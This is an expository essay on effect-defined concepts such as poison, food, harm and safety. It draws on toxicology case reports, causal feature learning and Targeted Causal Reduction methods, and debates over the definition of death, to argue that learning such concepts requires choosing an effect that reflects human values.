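# Concepts Defined by Their Effects on People: Poison, Food, Harm and Safety

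## What do all poisons, foods or harms have in common?

Poison, food, harm and safety are effect-defined concepts, which group things by their effects on living beings. The things in each group need not share an ingredient, shape or structure. A burn and a broken promise can both be harms, though no physical description fits both. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, now study these concepts because a system told to avoid harm must be able to recognise it among things that otherwise have little in common.

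In 2008, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two groups of substances: hemlock, cyanide and viper venom, which are poisons, and carrots, water and oxygen, which are not. Someone who could only look at the substances would struggle to find the difference, but someone who gave each of them to a person would find it quickly, because some of the people would die. The difference between a living person and a corpse is far easier to describe than any difference between the two groups of substances. As a first approximation, Yudkowsky therefore defined poison by its effect on the victim: a substance X is fatally poisonous if and only if administering X to a human Y causes Y to enter a state that counts as dead.

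Poison hemlock belongs to the carrot family and has a long, pale yellow root that looks very like a carrot, as Nunes, Pina and colleagues (2025) note in *Acute Intoxication With Poison Hemlock (Conium maculatum)*. One of their patients, a woman in her thirties, made soup from the roots and had seizures for an hour. A botanist who sorts by ancestry would group hemlock with carrots, and a chemist who sorts by structure would group its main toxins with nicotine, which they resemble, but neither would have a reason to group it with cyanide.

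### Dose, route, body and time

The definition is too loose if taken literally. A ton of carrots dropped on a person's head will also kill them, as Yudkowsky noted before giving the definition. People mean a substance that kills by disrupting the metabolism, in a dose too small to crush or choke anyone, at room temperature and low velocity. Each condition excludes a way of dying unrelated to poisoning.

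Water still counts as a poison if the definition requires metabolic harm rather than physical impact. *Acute Water Intoxication Leading to Dilutional Hyponatremia* (Sharma, Kumari and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy 38-year-old man who was told to keep his bladder full for a urine-flow test. He drank about 8 litres in three hours, lost consciousness and had a seizure. Healthy kidneys can excrete roughly a litre an hour. Any surplus dilutes the sodium in the blood and water moves into the cells, which can make the brain swell against the skull. The man recovered, but the two patients in *Unexplained Coma and Sudden Death in Psychiatric Patients* died of metabolic causes.

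A definition of poison has to specify both an amount and a period of time if it is to exclude water. *Of Mice and Men*, a review of overhydration, roughly estimates that 3 to 4 litres within an hour can cause symptoms in a healthy adult at rest, while people can tolerate about 20 litres over a day. Paracelsus's sixteenth-century maxim that the dose makes the poison is correct but incomplete, because a dose in litres doesn't specify how fast the water is drunk.

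How a poison enters the body also affects how much of it does harm. Atropine is the active substance in belladonna, or deadly nightshade. According to the *Monthly Summary* of medical news for September 1867, two grains (about 130 milligrams) by mouth easily kill a man, while a twentieth to a tenth of a grain under the skin is enough to injure him seriously.

"X is a poison" is short for a longer sentence that specifies how much X enters the body, how fast, by what route, and whose body it is. Speakers assume ordinary human circumstances for these details and rarely notice doing so. Hardly anyone drinks 8 litres of water in an afternoon, so people don't call water a poison.

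### One animal's food

Whether something is a food or a poison depends most on whose body it enters. In *De Rerum Natura* (translated by William Ellery Leonard, 1916), the Roman poet Lucretius wrote that one creature's food is another's fierce poison. His example was hellebore, which he said is deadly to people but fattens goats and quails. He thought this was because the passages that food particles travel through have different shapes in different animals. His account of particles and passages is obsolete, but it still makes sense to explain the difference by the fit between a substance and a body.

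Belladonna is a better-documented case. *Emerging Issues on Tropane Alkaloid Contamination of Food in Europe* estimates that ten to twenty of the berries may kill an adult. Rabbits, however, eat the leaves, and the *Monthly Summary* recounts how a Dr Ogle, who lectured on physiology at St George's Hospital, tested whether this harms them. He first put crushed leaves to a kitten's eye, and the pupil dilated, which showed that the plant was active. He then fed a healthy young rabbit nothing but the leaves for six days, and it stayed well. Other rabbits took two grains of pure atropine by mouth, enough to kill a man, without inconvenience. A drop of the rabbits' urine widened a cat's pupil, so they had absorbed the poison and it had done them next to no harm. But about fifteen and a half grains will kill a rabbit, so whether atropine is poisonous depends on the dose as well as the species.

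One rabbit on one diet is weak evidence by modern standards, but the main finding has held up. Vets still avoid atropine for slow heartbeats in rabbits because it has so little effect. The traditional explanation is that an enzyme in rabbit blood breaks the drug down, but *Pharmacokinetics of Intramuscular and Intravenous Glycopyrrolate in Juvenile New Zealand White Rabbits* notes that rabbits with no detectable enzyme also fail to respond. People can evidently classify substances correctly by their effects without being sure of the mechanism.

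The same substance can be far more poisonous to one species than to another. For TCDD, the best-known of the dioxin pollutants, *Mechanisms of Developmental Toxicity of Dioxins and Related Compounds* gives the dose that kills half the animals as 0.6 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in guinea pigs and 1,160 to 5,050 in hamsters, roughly two thousand to eight thousand times as much. *Household Food Items Toxic to Dogs and Cats* (Cortinovis and Caloni, 2016) describes human foods that can poison dogs, including onions, grapes and the sweetener xylitol.

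Whether something is a poison depends on the animal, but it is not a matter of opinion. In *Grounds of Goodness*, the philosopher Jeremy David Fix argues that nothing is food as such. A thing is food for some animal, and which animal depends on what its digestion can break down, distribute and expel. This relation holds whatever anyone thinks about it, and many things nourished and poisoned animals before there were people to classify them.

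Fix also makes the bolder claim that being edible is one way of being good for an animal, and that in general a thing is good for an animal to the extent that it helps the animal develop or exercise its capacities. On this view, what is good for an animal is itself a biological fact. Fix argues against the theory that things are good for human beings because human beings themselves have value. If that theory were right, other animals would need the same sort of value, and a value common to all of them could not explain why belladonna suits rabbits but kills people, whereas their different natures can. The argument works well for digestion, but it is less clearly sufficient for people's lives as a whole. A contraceptive pill, for example, hinders a bodily capacity on purpose, and those who take it regard that as the benefit. Fix can reply that the pill serves other capacities, but then someone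 has to weigh one capacity against another, and a description of human nature may not be enough to settle how.

### Terms for causes and values

Researchers studying how a machine might learn such concepts use terms from the study of causation, most of which can be introduced with the example of a dog eating chocolate. People can eat a lot of chocolate safely, but dogs break down its main stimulant, theobromine, slowly.

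A *micro-state* is a fine-grained description of a thing or situation, here the exact chemical make-up of what a dog has swallowed. A *macro-variable* is a coarse variable whose values are groups of micro-states, such as "enough theobromine to make this dog ill" and "not enough". Cortinovis and Caloni put the threshold for mild symptoms at about 20 milligrams of theobromine and caffeine per kilogram of body weight. Milk chocolate has around 2 milligrams of theobromine per gram, and baking chocolate has more than 14. Counting theobromine alone, a 10-kilogram dog reaches the threshold with about 100 grams of milk chocolate or about 14 grams of baking chocolate. These two meals have very different chemical make-ups, but both belong to the "enough" group.

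The two meals belong to the same group because of the *effect variable*, the outcome we compare when grouping micro-states. Here it is whether the dog falls ill. If it were how much weight the dog gains, the meals would belong to different groups, since one is seven times the size of the other.

An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable from outside, while observation records whatever value the variable happens to take. Ucar (2026), in *Divergent clinical outcomes after shared poison hemlock ingestion*, describes a married couple who ate hemlock from the same dish of wild greens. The husband, who was 71, needed a ventilator for 40 hours. His wife, three years younger, had eaten three spoonfuls and had a headache, blurred vision and some weakness in her legs. Dose probably explains the difference, as Ucar says, but the husband also had chronic lung disease and nobody measured how much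 toxin either of them took in, so the effect of dose can't be separated from that of his lung disease. Separating them would require the probability of respiratory failure under do(three spoonfuls) for a person with his lungs, which is a different quantity from the rate of failure among people who happened to eat three spoonfuls. Country people had long known that rabbits eat belladonna, but a grazing rabbit might stay healthy by eating little of the plant. Ogle's experiment avoided this problem because his rabbit could not choose what it ate.

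A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For example, it might assign 10 to an evening without symptoms, 7 to an evening with a headache and 0 to death. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes welfare from moral value with the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for those who receive the money. It may or may not be good for the giver. A utility function can reflect any one person's welfare, everyone's, or something else, such as the number of paperclips in the world.

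### The four concepts compared

With these terms it is possible to set the four words beside one another.

| Concept | The effect | On whom | Compared with what | Evaluation in the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Death or illness through the body's chemistry | An organism of some kind, at some dose | The same organism without the dose | Little if the effect is death, more if it is "illness" |
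| Food | Nourishment without poisoning | An organism with a certain digestion | Going without, or eating something else | Little for bare survival, more for a "good" diet |
| Harm | A life that goes worse | Any being that has welfare | An alternative course of events, or a level of welfare that counts as normal | A great deal |
| Safety | A low enough chance of harm | Everyone whom the thing might affect | A level of risk that someone accepts | All that harm carries, and a judgement about risk |

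For most purposes, poison is the most factual of these concepts. A toxicologist who takes death within a day as the effect can test whether a substance causes it. But the concept still involves a choice. A poison that destroys one of a person's kidneys and one that destroys most of the brain both damage an organ, and people call only the second fatal because of what they care about. A category is *value-laden* when nobody can find its boundary without knowing what people care about.

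How good a food is depends partly on what the person would otherwise eat. Ship's biscuit is good food for a sailor who would otherwise starve and poor food for someone with plenty of other food, even though the biscuit and how they digest it may be identical.

The same act can harm one person and benefit another, depending on what would have happened otherwise. The doctors who treated the man with water intoxication ran concentrated saline into a central vein, gave him drugs against seizures and kept him in intensive care until the fifth day. The saline was dangerous because a rapid rise in sodium can damage the nervous system, so Sharma and colleagues limited the rise to 8 units in the first day. This treatment would have harmed a healthy visitor, but it benefited the patient because the alternative was more seizures and possibly death. That alternative is the *baseline*, and any formal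 definition of harm needs a rule for choosing it.

Calling something safe also involves deciding how to handle uncertainty. Some dogs have eaten as much as a kilogram of raisins without symptoms, while others have died after a handful, and researchers do not know which component is responsible. Cortinovis and Caloni advise owners and vets to treat any quantity as a potential problem. This sensible advice rests on both the case reports and the view that a dog's kidneys matter much more than the cost of an unnecessary trip to the vet. Someone who weighed those differently could accept the same facts about raisins and set a different limit.

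Harm depends on welfare, and safety depends on harm. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. In 1984 Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three kinds, and his division is now standard. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes it and then criticises it. According to hedonist theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, whether or not the person feels satisfied. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person regardless of their attitude to them. Fix's account in terms of capacities is closest to the list theories.

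The disagreement extends to particular cases, even when all sides agree on every detail of the chemistry and symptoms. Suppose a drug leaves people permanently contented but unable to follow a conversation. A hedonist has grounds to call it a medicine, while an objective list theorist who counts knowledge and friendship as goods has grounds to call it a poison. A desire theorist's answer will depend on what the patients wanted from their lives.

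A learning system that uses "dead within a day" as its effect variable can sort doses without relying on any particular view of welfare. Harm has no equally simple outcome to record. Must someone specify welfare before a system can learn these concepts, or can it learn them some other way? If someone must, who decides how to specify it, given that the people affected disagree about what makes a life go well?

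## How can an algorithm learn such a concept once the effect is chosen?

Once someone has chosen the effect, a learner could try each micro-state many times, record how often the effect follows, and group the micro-states that produce it equally often. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) turned this idea into a precisely defined method called causal feature learning. They developed it for images, where a micro-state is the setting of every pixel and the effect is something a person, animal or robot does on seeing the image. The definitions work equally well for sounds, smells or market data, as they note, and for doses of a substance.

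Let x stand for a micro-state and E for the effect. Two micro-states x₁ and x₂ belong to the same class if and only if

P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂)).

Two values x₁ and x₂ belong to the same class when bringing about x₁ makes the effect exactly as probable as bringing about x₂. The classes make up the *causal partition*, and the macro-variable has one value per class. Someone who knows only that value can predict the result of an intervention as well as someone who knows every detail of x.

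The learner never compares the micro-states with each other, only their results, so hemlock's likeness to a carrot makes no difference.

### Observing and intervening

Most data come from watching what happens, without any experiment. A learner with such data can still form classes, by putting x₁ and x₂ together when P(E | x₁) = P(E | x₂). Chalupka and colleagues call the result the *observational partition*. It is what an ordinary image classifier learns, and it can differ from the causal partition because of hidden circumstances, h, that influence both x and E:

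P(E | x) = Σ P(E | x, h) P(h | x)

P(E | do(x)) = Σ P(E | x, h) P(h)

Both lines are averages over the hidden circumstances and differ only in the weights. Under observation, each circumstance is weighted by how common it is among the cases where x occurred, while under intervention it is weighted by how common it is overall, because the experimenter brings about x regardless of the circumstances.

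A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Chalupka and colleagues point out that the same reading may well cause someone who sees it to pack an umbrella. Whether the needle's position is a cause therefore depends on the effect in question.

Their main example uses black-and-white images. Two hidden switches are each on half the time. One puts a vertical bar somewhere in the image, and the other puts in a horizontal bar. A behaviour T becomes more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar. It also becomes more likely when the vertical-bar switch is on, but that switch acts on T directly, not through the image. Suppose T has a probability of 0.1 to start with, a horizontal bar adds 0.4, and the vertical-bar switch adds 0.3.

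| Image | Probability of T when the image occurs naturally | Probability of T when an experimenter draws the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The images fall into four observational classes but only two causal ones, those with a horizontal bar and those without. The vertical bar helps predict T because it shows that the switch is on. Drawing one by hand doesn't change the switch, so it doesn't make T more likely.

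### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, each causal class consists of two whole observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that this pattern is normal. In almost all the possible arrangements of hidden variables, images and behaviour that would produce a given observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, so observation may split a causal class but never mixes members of different causal classes.

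"Almost all" here means all except a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of possible arrangements, just as a line takes up no area in a square. In the bars example, the theorem would exclude the case where the vertical-bar switch added 0.4 instead of 0.3. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then both occur with T half the time, so they would be in the same observational class, although their probabilities under intervention would be 0.3 and 0.7. This mistake depends on two quantities matching exactly, so any slight change in either would remove it. The proof shows that, in general, two images with different causal effects can have the same observed probability only if the parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation have no volume unless it holds everywhere, and this one does not.

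The theorem reduces the number of experiments a learner needs. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible micro-states, or about 10³⁰, and nobody could test them all. Instead, a learner can use existing data to sort images into observational classes, then pick one image from each class and estimate P(E | do(x)) for that image alone. It assigns that estimate to every other image in the class and merges classes whose estimates agree. The bars example needs four experiments, each repeated often enough to estimate a probability.

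How much testing this saves depends on how many images share each observational class. If hidden circumstances gave every image a slightly different observed probability, each image would be its own class and the learner would have to test them all.

One experiment per class was enough to label the images in the data, but even in the bar example it was not enough to teach a neural network where the boundary between classes ran among images unlike them. Chalupka and colleagues trained a small network on these labels and used it to make the smallest change to an image that would switch its causal class. These changes failed almost 40% of the time. The researchers then tested the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds the failure rate was about 6%, and the network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical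 ones.

In another of their experiments, the effect was whether people would say that an image showed a particular handwritten digit, such as a 7. In each round, the networks altered 10,000 images, five online workers typed what they saw in each one, and the majority decided the label. The procedure was otherwise much the same as before. Mathematically, a person's judgement can be an effect in the same way as a death or the firing of a neuron.

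### Six substances and three effects

The concept an algorithm learns depends heavily on the chosen effect, as an imaginary trial shows. Researchers give each volunteer a fixed dose of one substance, chosen at random from cyanide, carbon monoxide, ethanol, glucose, peanut protein and saline. They record whether the volunteer dies within a day, whether the volunteer gets a useful amount of food energy from the dose, and whether the volunteer is unable to drive an hour later. The probabilities below are invented.

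| Substance | Death within a day | Usable food energy | Unable to drive after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Ethanol | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Glucose | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Peanut protein | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Saline | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Causal feature learning goes down one column at a time and puts equal numbers together. This gives three partitions of the same six doses:

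- Death within a day: {cyanide, carbon monoxide} and {ethanol, glucose, peanut protein, saline}
- Usable food energy: {ethanol, glucose, peanut protein} and {cyanide, carbon monoxide, saline}
- Unable to drive after an hour: {cyanide, carbon monoxide, ethanol} and {glucose, peanut protein, saline}

The first partition matches "fatal poison", the second is close to one sense of "food", and the third roughly matches the meaning of "impairing substance" in a traffic law. Ethanol is grouped with glucose in one partition and with cyanide in another. All three partitions are correct, and a learner with unlimited data about any one of the effects would find only the partition for that effect.

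Now suppose that all the volunteers have a peanut allergy and that the dose of peanut protein kills them with a probability of 0.2, while the other numbers in the first column stay the same. The partition for death within a day becomes:

- {cyanide, carbon monoxide}, {peanut protein} and {ethanol, glucose, saline}

Only the volunteers' bodies have changed, not the chemistry of the doses or the effect variable. The trial can't determine whether the concept should follow the effects on the allergic volunteers or on the others.

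A mixed population gives a less clear result. If 2% of the volunteers are allergic, the probability of death after peanut protein is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.0138. This differs from 0.01, so strictly peanut protein should still have its own class. But a trial would need roughly 13,000 volunteers per substance to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and a smaller trial would probably group peanut protein with glucose. The average also hides the number that matters most to an allergic person, their own risk of 0.2. One remedy is to specify whose body the substance enters, which formally means making the person part of the micro-state. The twelve combinations of substance and type of person then fall into three classes: four combinations with a probability of death of 0.9, seven with 0.01, and peanut protein given to someone with an allergy.

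The definition of a class requires exactly equal probabilities, which estimates from real trials never show. Two poisons might have estimates of 0.91 and 0.88, and someone has to decide whether those are close enough. Researchers who adapted the method have had to make such decisions explicit. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) adapts it to agents with utility functions, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) adapts it to social data. The social-science version assumes that there are finitely many classes and that probabilities vary smoothly except at certain boundaries, so that a clustering program can find the classes.

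### When people avoid what harms them

The six substances also show where the Causal Coarsening Theorem helps and where it can mislead. Suppose the 0.01 in the first column comes from people who were already seriously ill. They make up 5% of the population, and a fifth of them will die within a day whatever they take. Hospitals give saline mainly to the sick, so perhaps half of the people on a saline drip are seriously ill, and one in ten people on a drip will die within a day. The records alone would therefore show three classes: the two poisons at 0.9, saline at 0.1, and the other three substances at 0.01. Under the theorem, we only need to test one member of each class, so we run three trials instead of six. The saline trial gives 0.01, so saline goes back in the class with ethanol, glucose and peanut protein.

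The same shortcut can fail with allergies. People who know they are allergic avoid peanuts. If every allergic person does so, only non-allergic people eat peanuts, and the records show the same death rate for peanut protein as for glucose. A learner that tested only glucose from this class would conclude that peanuts are equally harmless to the whole population, when the probability of death under intervention is 0.0138.

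This doesn't contradict the theorem. If nobody in some circumstance eats peanuts, the rate of eating them there is exactly zero, and "almost all" excludes such cases. If a few allergic people eat peanuts by accident, the observed rates will differ slightly and the theorem will apply again, but the difference may be far too small to see in the records. The excluded cases have measure zero among the mathematical possibilities, but real situations aren't drawn from those possibilities at random. People deliberately avoid what they know will harm them, so we should expect such cases with poisons and other dangers, and observation is least reliable for the dangers people have learned to avoid.

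### Recording everything

A learner might seem able to do without a chosen effect by recording everything that happens after each intervention. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) extended their method in this direction by grouping outcomes as well as causes. Two outcomes belong together if every intervention makes them equally probable. The coarsening theorem holds for both causes and outcomes.

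Chalupka and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated brain experiment with 100 neurons and 10,000 images. A horizontal bar in an image made half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm of 30 beats a second, each with a probability of 0.8. The other neurons did not respond to the images, but half the time they fired in a strong rhythm anyway. A program that sorted the recordings by general resemblance would have divided them by this irrelevant rhythm. The algorithm instead sorted them by which images made them probable, and it recovered the right four classes of image (neither bar, horizontal, vertical, or both) and the right four classes of response. It began with too many classes and merged those with similar probabilities. The researchers recommend doing the merging by hand in practice.

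So an algorithm can find the coarse effect as well as the coarse cause. This seems to weaken the claim that somebody has to supply the effect, but the experimenter still decides what to measure. In the simulation, the recordings covered only those 100 neurons, so an effect anywhere else in the animal would not have appeared in the data.

Measuring more effects would not recover the concept of poison either. If the researchers in the imaginary trial took full blood tests instead of recording deaths, the two poisons would no longer fall into the same class, because the tests would show that carbon monoxide binds to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, whereas cyanide stops cells from using oxygen. Each of the six substances would probably have its own class. This partition would be accurate, but it would contain no class of poisons, because the poisons form a class only if we ignore most of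 what the substances do to the body.

Chalupka and colleagues have a formal way to ignore some differences between effects. After finding the full set of effects, one can group them more coarsely and work out which causes then become equivalent. For someone who cares only whether the pulse occurs, the four classes of image reduce to two, those with a horizontal bar and those without. The researchers call these coarser pairs *subsidiary* causes and effects, and a second algorithm finds them all by trying every possible grouping of the effects. Six classes of effect can already be grouped in 203 ways. Grouping the blood results by whether the patient survived would recover the class of poisons, but it would be one entry in a long list, and nobody would have a word for most of the others.

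Perhaps a learner could prefer the groupings that match real mechanisms, without asking anyone what matters. Coarse pairs that work independently of each other, as the two bars do, are rare among all mathematically possible systems, and Chalupka and colleagues take them as strong evidence of separate physical mechanisms. Preferring such groupings would probably work for "substances that bind to haemoglobin". It looks much less promising for poison, because cyanide and carbon monoxide kill by different mechanisms and people group them by their shared result. Harm would be harder still, because it includes broken promises as well as burns.

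### Targeted Causal Reduction

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) make the choice of effect an explicit first step in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*. Their method, Targeted Causal Reduction, is meant to explain events in scientific simulations, which may contain thousands of continuously varying quantities. It starts with a *detector*, a function that takes the whole state of the simulation, X, and returns a single number, the target variable Y, which represents whether the phenomenon of interest occurred, or how strongly. The detector is chosen in advance, and training does not change it.

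The learner then looks for a small number of high-level causes, Z, that account for the changes in Y. It runs the simulation many times and gives the low-level quantities random pushes, adding a little to each instead of setting it to a fixed value. If it fixed hundreds of quantities at once, some interventions would mask the effects of others. From the results it learns how to calculate Z from the state of the simulation, how to translate a set of low-level pushes into a single push on Z, and how Y depends on Z. To make the small model respond to pushes as the simulation does, training minimises the average distance, over many interventions, between the probabilities in the two. No push can act on Y directly in the small model, so every change in Y must come through the learned causes.

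In one test, Kekić and colleagues simulated four objects joined by springs and drifting on a plane, with masses of 0.5, 0.83, 0.17 and 1.5 units. They ran 10,000 simulations with small random changes to the velocity of every object at every step, and chose the diagonal speed of the system's centre of mass as the target. The correct answer is known from physics. The spring forces cancel out, so the centre's speed depends only on the system's total momentum, which changes more when a heavy object's velocity changes than when a light object's velocity changes by the same amount.

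The method found this without being given any physics. It learned two causes, one for motion along each axis, with almost equal influence on the target (coefficients of 0.226 and 0.220, ignoring the sign). Each cause weighted a change in a mass's velocity in proportion to the mass, so the heaviest counted about nine times as much as the lightest. But the researchers had asked for two causes and added penalties to keep them separate and balanced. Without these penalties, the two directions became mixed.

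In a related test, they simulated eight equal masses in two unconnected groups and chose horizontal speed as the target. The learned causes now corresponded to the two groups and no longer included vertical motion. A vertical push had been half of the explanation for diagonal speed, but it was irrelevant to horizontal speed. Similarly, ethanol belongs with cyanide when the chosen effect is impaired driving, but not when it is death.

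In this first version, Z could only be a weighted sum of the low-level quantities. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, removed that restriction and used the method to find out why trained control programs succeed or fail. One program had learned by trial and error to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. In each 200-step attempt, the researchers added random changes to the motor's force during the first 75 steps, and their target was the total reward over the remaining 125. They ran 100 attempts with each of 100,000 different sets of changes.

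The analysis unexpectedly showed that the program did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the bias had to come from the program. A comparison of the average rewards from the two sides confirmed the bias. The linear version of the method had missed it because that version gives each quantity a single weight at each moment. It can show that a larger angle is better or worse on average, but not that two kinds of swing lead to different results.

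Greater flexibility makes it harder to be sure that the learned cause is the right one. The 2025 paper proves that, for a certain class of systems, if a perfectly consistent high-level cause exists, it is the only one, apart from changes of scale and starting point. Kekić and colleagues also tested the method on ten artificial systems where they knew the answer, and it converged on that answer each time. However, the proof assumes that the learner can try every possible intervention. They conjecture that if the experiments leave part of the range untested, infinitely many causes will fit the results equally well, a difficulty toxicologists also have with untested doses.

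Somebody wrote the formula for the reward in the pendulum task. At each step it subtracts the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, a tenth of the square of its speed, and a thousandth of the square of the motor's force. If the penalty for force had been much larger, the target would have been closer to "uses little power", and the analysis might have picked out different swings as failures. Data about pendulums couldn't show that a thousandth was the right figure, because it reflects how much the designer cared about power compared with balance.

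Causal feature learning and Targeted Causal Reduction therefore both take the effect as an input and discover the grouping. Given enough suitable experiments, they can identify which of a vast number of micro-states belong together, including ones that no person would have thought to compare. Someone still has to provide the column of results or the detector function. A detector for harm would have to take in everything that happened to a person and return a number for how much worse their life had gone.

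## Why is a physical effect such as death not enough?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a learning system could not find every fatal poison without knowing something about what people value, because those values help to decide which bodies count as dead. Death looks much easier to detect than harm, since a machine can check whether a heart has stopped. But on his argument, defining a fatal poison as anything that stops the heart would not remove the need to know what people value.

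### Two poisons

Yudkowsky imagined two poisons. P1 makes one of the victim's kidneys wither away. P2 kills nearly all the neurons in the brain but leaves enough of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, for the body to keep breathing as long as a hospital feeds it. Both poisons destroy an organ and leave a breathing body, yet his imagined reader calls only P2 fatal, because people can live with one kidney but someone whose brain is gone is dead. Yudkowsky argued that people draw this line because they care much more about their brains than their kidneys, and that making predictions doesn't require it. The line helps them choose between the poisons, since anyone who had to swallow one would take P1.

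As it stands, the argument is too strong. Even a learner with no preferences has good reason to tell P1 from P2, because P1's victim will go home and answer questions and P2's victim never will. But whether P2 belongs with P1 or with cyanide depends on what the learner wants to predict. P2's victim is much more like P1's than like a corpse in pulse, breathing and digestion, but just like a corpse when it comes to conversation. Two people who want to predict different things can therefore have all the facts and still sort the poisons differently.

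*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (Davis, 2021) uses a number-guessing problem to show how values affect which categories are useful. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random. The best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half of the possibilities, and so does learning whether it is above or below 4.5. But learning odd or even only lowers the error to 5, while learning above or below 4.5 lowers it to 1.25. It follows from arithmetic that "small or large" is the better pair of categories for anyone who cares about the size of the number. Davis concludes that our values determine which features we want to predict and how we measure closeness, and that the data then determine the categories.

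In the discussion below the essay, Davis acknowledged that the number example depends entirely on which feature is chosen. For someone who needs to know whether a number is even, 2 is closer to 12,342 than to 3. The disagreement about P2 is also about which feature matters, so more data about its victims wouldn't resolve it.

### The boundary of death

Yudkowsky then imagined a harder case, in which a poison turns most of a woman's cerebral cortex to fluid but she goes on breathing. He called her Terry, after Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube, before she died in 2005. Yudkowsky reasoned that if someone removed Terry's whole brain and burned it while keeping her body alive, the person would certainly have died. But the poison leaves some of her brain, so it is unclear whether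 it killed her or only damaged her.

Doctors could scan Terry's brain, test her DNA or see whether she recognises herself in a mirror. None of these tests would show whether she was a person until people agreed on which facts were relevant. Yudkowsky objected to anyone who claimed that one such fact settled the question, whether they argued that she was a person because she had human DNA or that she wasn't because her cortex had eroded.

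Under the *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a model law that every American state has adopted in some form, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". P2's victim still breathes, using part of the brainstem, and so is legally alive. P2 is therefore not fatal under this law, although Yudkowsky's imagined reader thought it obvious that it was.

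The next table compares the model law with two other criteria that people have proposed.

| Victim's condition | Dead if the heart has stopped for good | Dead under the model law | Dead if consciousness has gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, breathing and brain have all stopped (cyanide) | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| No brain function, but a ventilator keeps the heart going | Alive | Dead | Dead |
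| Most of the brain destroyed, but still breathing (P2) | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| One kidney destroyed (P1) | Alive | Alive | Alive |

The two middle rows describe real patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* recounts the case of a girl, Jahi McMath, whom doctors in California declared dead in 2013 because of the condition of her brain. Doctors in New Jersey declared her dead again in 2018 because her circulation and breathing had stopped. If a poison had caused her injuries, it would have killed her in 2013 by the brain criterion, but not until 2018 by the criterion of circulation and breathing.

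Doctors do not apply the model law literally either. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how concentrated the urine is. In practice, doctors take "all functions" to mean the functions that the standard examination covers. The Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft revision of the model law, offered a choice between keeping the old wording and replacing it with a permanent coma and the loss of certain other functions. Further research could show exactly what the hypothalamus does for these patients, but it couldn't show whether a person with only that function left is alive.

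Neurologists disagree about why brain death counts as death. In *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, 97% were comfortable diagnosing death from brain death, but most did not accept the usual justification, that the body has stopped working as a unified whole. The main alternative was that death is the loss of the higher brain, which would mean that patients in a permanent vegetative state are dead while they are awake and breathing.

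The public also disagrees about who counts as dead. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2004 telephone survey of 1,351 people in Ohio, who were asked about hypothetical patients. About 86% considered a brain-dead patient dead, 57% considered a comatose patient dead, and 34% considered a vegetative patient dead. P2's victim most resembles the vegetative patient, so perhaps only a third of the respondents would have called P2 fatal.

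The survey probably overstates how much people's values differ, though. Some of the 57% may not have known that people can recover from comas. *Death pluralism*, an article proposing that the law should allow for more than one definition of death, cites a review of 43 studies with more than 18,000 participants, which found that people generally don't understand even the undisputed biology of brain death. Better information might remove some of the disagreement among the public, but is less likely to do so among neurologists, who know the biology.

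Some reasons for changing the definition of death have nothing to do with the patient. In 1968 a Harvard committee recommended brain death as a new standard, after ventilators began keeping people with severe brain damage alive and surgeons began transplanting organs successfully. The ethicists Peter Singer and Charles Camosy, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, cite archival research showing that the committee explicitly discussed the need to change the definition. In 2025 the cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar and two colleagues proposed counting irreversibly comatose patients on life support as dead, in order to obtain more organs. In a post quoted by Townhall's *NYT Op-Ed* (2025), Jauhar wrote that death is "also a social choice". Dugdale (2025), a physician, replied that the proposal would mean killing some people to save others. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the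 dead donor rule'*, reports a continuing argument over a procedure that keeps blood flowing through a donor's organs.

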